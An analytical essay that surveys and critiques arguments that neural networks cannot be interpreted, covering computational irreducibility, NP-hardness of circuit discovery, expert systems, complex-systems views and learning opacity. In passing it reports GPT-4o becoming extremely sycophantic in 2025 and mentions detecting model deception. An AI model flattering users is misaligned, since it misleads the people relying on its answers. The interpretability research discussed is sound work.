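A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to carry out every step. The position of a clock's second hand after a million ticks is reducible, because anyone can divide by 60 and take the remainder. In 2024 the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram applied this idea to trained networks. Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, argues roughly as follows:

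1. Training keeps whatever works, and what it finds is usually computationally irreducible.
2. An irreducible process has no high-level account of how it reaches its outcome.
3. People therefore can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained system.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around, where the only explanation of the wall's pattern is that those were the stones available. He also thinks that forcing trained systems to be understandable would make them much less powerful.

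Wolfram's evidence comes from very simple systems that he evolved and then drew. One was a row of cells, each in one of three colours. A rule determined each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, which makes 27 cases. Wolfram changed one case at a time, looking for a pattern that would die out after exactly 40 steps. Different runs produced different rules that worked, and he could see no clear mechanism in any of them. In another system, each cell could use either of two rules at each step, and the target was 50 steps. A person could solve this by using the second rule at one well-chosen point, but evolving the system usually produced a more complicated solution.

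A process can have a high-level explanation even if it is irreducible, meaning that its result cannot be predicted without running every step. SHA-256, a standard method for turning a file into a 256-bit fingerprint, repeats a short series of operations 64 times for each block of the file. Nobody knows how to find the fingerprint without carrying out these operations, as its designers intended. Engineers can still explain the purpose of the operations, which is to mix the data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. For a trained network, a shortcut to the output would often be of little use anyway, since anyone with the weights can run the network.

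Wolfram also did not prove that the systems he evolved were irreducible. He judged them largely by how complicated they looked. The waveforms in Thompson's tone discriminator also looked absurd until Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit. Other searches have produced methods that people could identify, such as comb sort and addition on a circle. The 50-step task had a simple solution, so the obscurity of the evolved solutions came from the way Wolfram searched rather than the task.

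Wolfram himself allows a "loophole", which is that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility. These are regularities that people can describe, much as they can describe a gas without following its molecules. He doubts whether the pockets in trained networks will correspond to anything people care about. Experiments can test this, and some have had encouraging results. For example, the way a language model finds the last digit of 36 + 59 is such a regularity, and it is part of how the model gets the answer.

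### The cost of finding the parts that matter

A network might have a short explanation that would take too long to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for small circuits within a network that can reproduce its behaviour on their own. Trying every set of neurons quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow, and computing exact Shapley values runs into the same problem.

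They proved that the problem is NP-complete when the network circuit only has to work for one given input. A proposed solution is then easy to check, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. If the network circuit has to work for every possible input, even checking a proposal can be infeasible. The problem is still hard when the network is shallow, and also when the network circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

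Some less ambitious searches are easy, as a toy network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) helps to show. The network has two inputs, a and b, and six units. Unit 1 outputs b, units 2 and 3 both output a, units 4 and 5 both output "a or b but not both", and unit 6 always outputs 0. The network combines all six by "exclusive or", so equal signals cancel in pairs and the output is b. The table shows four ways a network circuit can be "minimal".

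| Kind of network circuit | Units in it | What removing units does |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | all six | removing unit 1 breaks it, but removing unit 6 does not |
| Locally minimal | 1, 2 and 3 | removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| Subset-minimal | 2 and 4 | any removal breaks it, though a smaller network circuit exists |
| Smallest possible | 1 | removing it leaves nothing |

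An analyst can quickly find a quasi-minimal network circuit for a single input by putting the units in a fixed order and repeatedly halving the range to find a point where removing one more unit breaks the behaviour. With 1,000 units, this takes about ten tests, while a simple search for a locally minimal network circuit may take up to about a million. Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods, which remove one component at a time, give useful results because they can find quasi-minimal network circuits. This would also explain why the results often include unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the tests.

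The example also shows that the smallest circuit in a network is not always the whole explanation. Unit 1 can do the job alone, and so can units 2 and 4 together, but the full network uses all of them. Someone who reported only unit 1 would not know what happens if unit 3 fails.

Worst-case hardness means that any fast method will fail on some networks, but training may not produce those networks. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the single-input problem can be translated into satisfiability, an NP-complete problem that existing programs often solve in practice. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in standard vision models using a program that proves facts about networks. They could guarantee that these circuits matched the full model across a continuous range of inputs, while circuits found by sampling methods stopped matching it after tiny changes to the input.

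Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but say the evidence so far "speaks against this". They still write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Their theorems apply equally to a network that somebody wired by hand and can explain. The theorems concern the difficulty of recovering an explanation from the wiring alone, so they give no reason to think that an explanation doesn't exist.

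### Whether valuable abilities can be written as rules

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues from the history of expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules collected from specialists and were popular in the 1980s:

1. Suppose that a language model can be fully explained.
2. Then a set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
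3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that nobody can fully write as rules.

The problem is in step 4. It is true of the expert systems people built, but the argument works only if it is true of every possible expert system. The builders could use only what specialists were able to tell them. Rules recovered from a trained model could be far more numerous and could include knowledge that no specialist had put into words.

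"Human-readable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person can read each rule, or that one person can take in the whole set. In the first sense, a readable set of rules already matches a language model, because the model is a long list of multiplications and additions. Many ordinary programs are not readable in the second sense, although programmers wrote every line of them.

Even if no set of rules were complete, the abilities left out wouldn't have to be the valuable ones. Adding two numbers is valuable, and researchers have traced much of how one model does it.

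Cheng also argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out language models explaining themselves. Roughly, the theorem means that no consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth about whole numbers. It doesn't prevent a system from containing a complete description of itself, and many programs print their own source code. Cheng adds that if a larger system explained a smaller one, someone would then have to explain the larger system. But whoever or whatever proposes the explanation, people can test it by altering the smaller model.

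Cheng's deeper claim is that human language, logic and mathematics work with separate items, while a model's parameters all influence one another continuously. Cheng illustrates this with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. His best cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on his blade and much else, and these all affect one another. If-then rules may well describe this skill badly, but equations can describe things that change together. Beer's equation does this for neurons, and engineers use similar equations for aircraft and power grids. A language model is also less continuous than Cook Ding's knife, because digital computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits.

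Cheng thinks interpretability research can narrow the most dangerous gaps in our understanding of AI systems, but would rather rely on limiting what the systems have permission to do than on understanding them completely.

### Complex systems and simple mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that explaining a model from its smallest parts is probably impractical. They regard language models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact, and point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule of air. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they suggest that if a paragraph of less than a kilobyte could describe the model, people might not have needed such a large one. A short description would also leave out the rare cases that no simple rule covers,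 which are often the dangerous ones.

They support this with a list of methods and results that disappointed. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that are supposed to have influenced a network's decision. A 2020 study found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers gave layers of the network random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a model with 70 billion weights that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

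These are good reasons to distrust particular methods, but standard methods also failed on a microprocessor that engineers fully understand, so their failure doesn't show that a system can't be explained. Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is also too strict. Nobody could fully describe an airliner in a paragraph or keep all of it in mind, but its makers can explain it one part at a time. Nobody yet knows whether a large language model can be explained this way. The concern about rare cases is harder to answer, because any summary may leave out the case that matters.

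Hendrycks and Hiscott would start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can strengthen or suppress to change a model's behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply that the search for mechanisms was never limited to the smallest parts. A biologist can explain how a nerve cell fires by the opening and closing of channels in its membrane, or treat the firing as one step in a larger mechanism, and both accounts are equally mechanistic. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, since the most useful division may depend on whether the goal is to control its output or detect deception.

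If they are right, much of the disagreement is about where to start. But starting with larger patterns does not avoid the problem of rare cases. A single pattern for honesty is also a summary, and it may miss an unusual kind of lie.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the broader view that the best models will always be uninterpretable. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the obstacle is access, but it is less convincing about complexity, because people designed the training and not the mechanisms it produced. Models that can search the web also aren't closed systems.

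Potts admits he can't yet point to a success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing its standing instructions and the later stages of its training. As far as is publicly known, analysis of the model's internal mechanisms played no part. (Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published soon after his essay, came closer to such a success.) Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

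One argument is that if a theory of deep learning existed, researchers would have found it by now. Simon and colleagues reply that the most successful networks are recent, that experiments on them give quick answers, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They compare their own work to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology.

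Their theory would leave out detail on purpose. It might predict how a model's error will fall as the model gets bigger, but not explain why the model refused a particular request. Such a theory could succeed completely without refuting Hendrycks and Hiscott. Wolfram also expects regularities in overall measures such as training curves, and doubts only that they will reveal how a network processes information.

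### Opaque to someone, or opaque in principle

Most of these arguments depend on the observer's limits, so they don't show that a system is opaque in principle. Rao counts an explanation as interpretable if its shortest program is below some length, which represents how much a person can take in. Suzuki and Wang also rely on limits to how much people can read and remember. Adolfi and colleagues' results concern computing time. A reader with a much larger memory or a much faster computer could understand more. No observer could write an exact program shorter than the shortest one, but this limit isn't specific to neural networks and also applies to a telephone directory.

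Philosophers have mostly written about opacity for human beings. Even essential opacity, in Paul Humphreys's sense, is relative to a particular kind of observer.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, ask whether some opacity comes from the way networks learn. They separate prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns a trained network has picked up, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how its weights changed during training. They find three sources of learning opacity:

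- **Starting weights.** In one experiment, two ways of choosing the random starting weights led to error rates that differed by up to 12 percentage points. In another, a network learned with one way and failed to learn with the other.
- **Feedback.** Each change to a weight depends on all the current weights, and then affects later changes to the others.
- **Training data.** The way the weights change is sensitive to the examples in the training set.

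Removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity "may hence be irreducible".

To illustrate sensitivity to a starting value, they use a formula from population biology in which each value comes from the one before:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996. This sensitivity makes prediction very difficult in nature, because nobody can measure the starting value exactly. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that training is different, since researchers can know every starting weight and repeat the whole process. But researchers can't anticipate roughly what will happen without running it. Better theory could narrow that gap. The formula is just as sensitive as training, yet mathematicians understand it well enough to directly calculate its value after any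 number of steps.

A network can also be easier to understand than its training. Nanda and colleagues explained how their network added numbers, but couldn't predict when its accuracy would jump. Later work on modular addition has also explained some effects of the starting weights.
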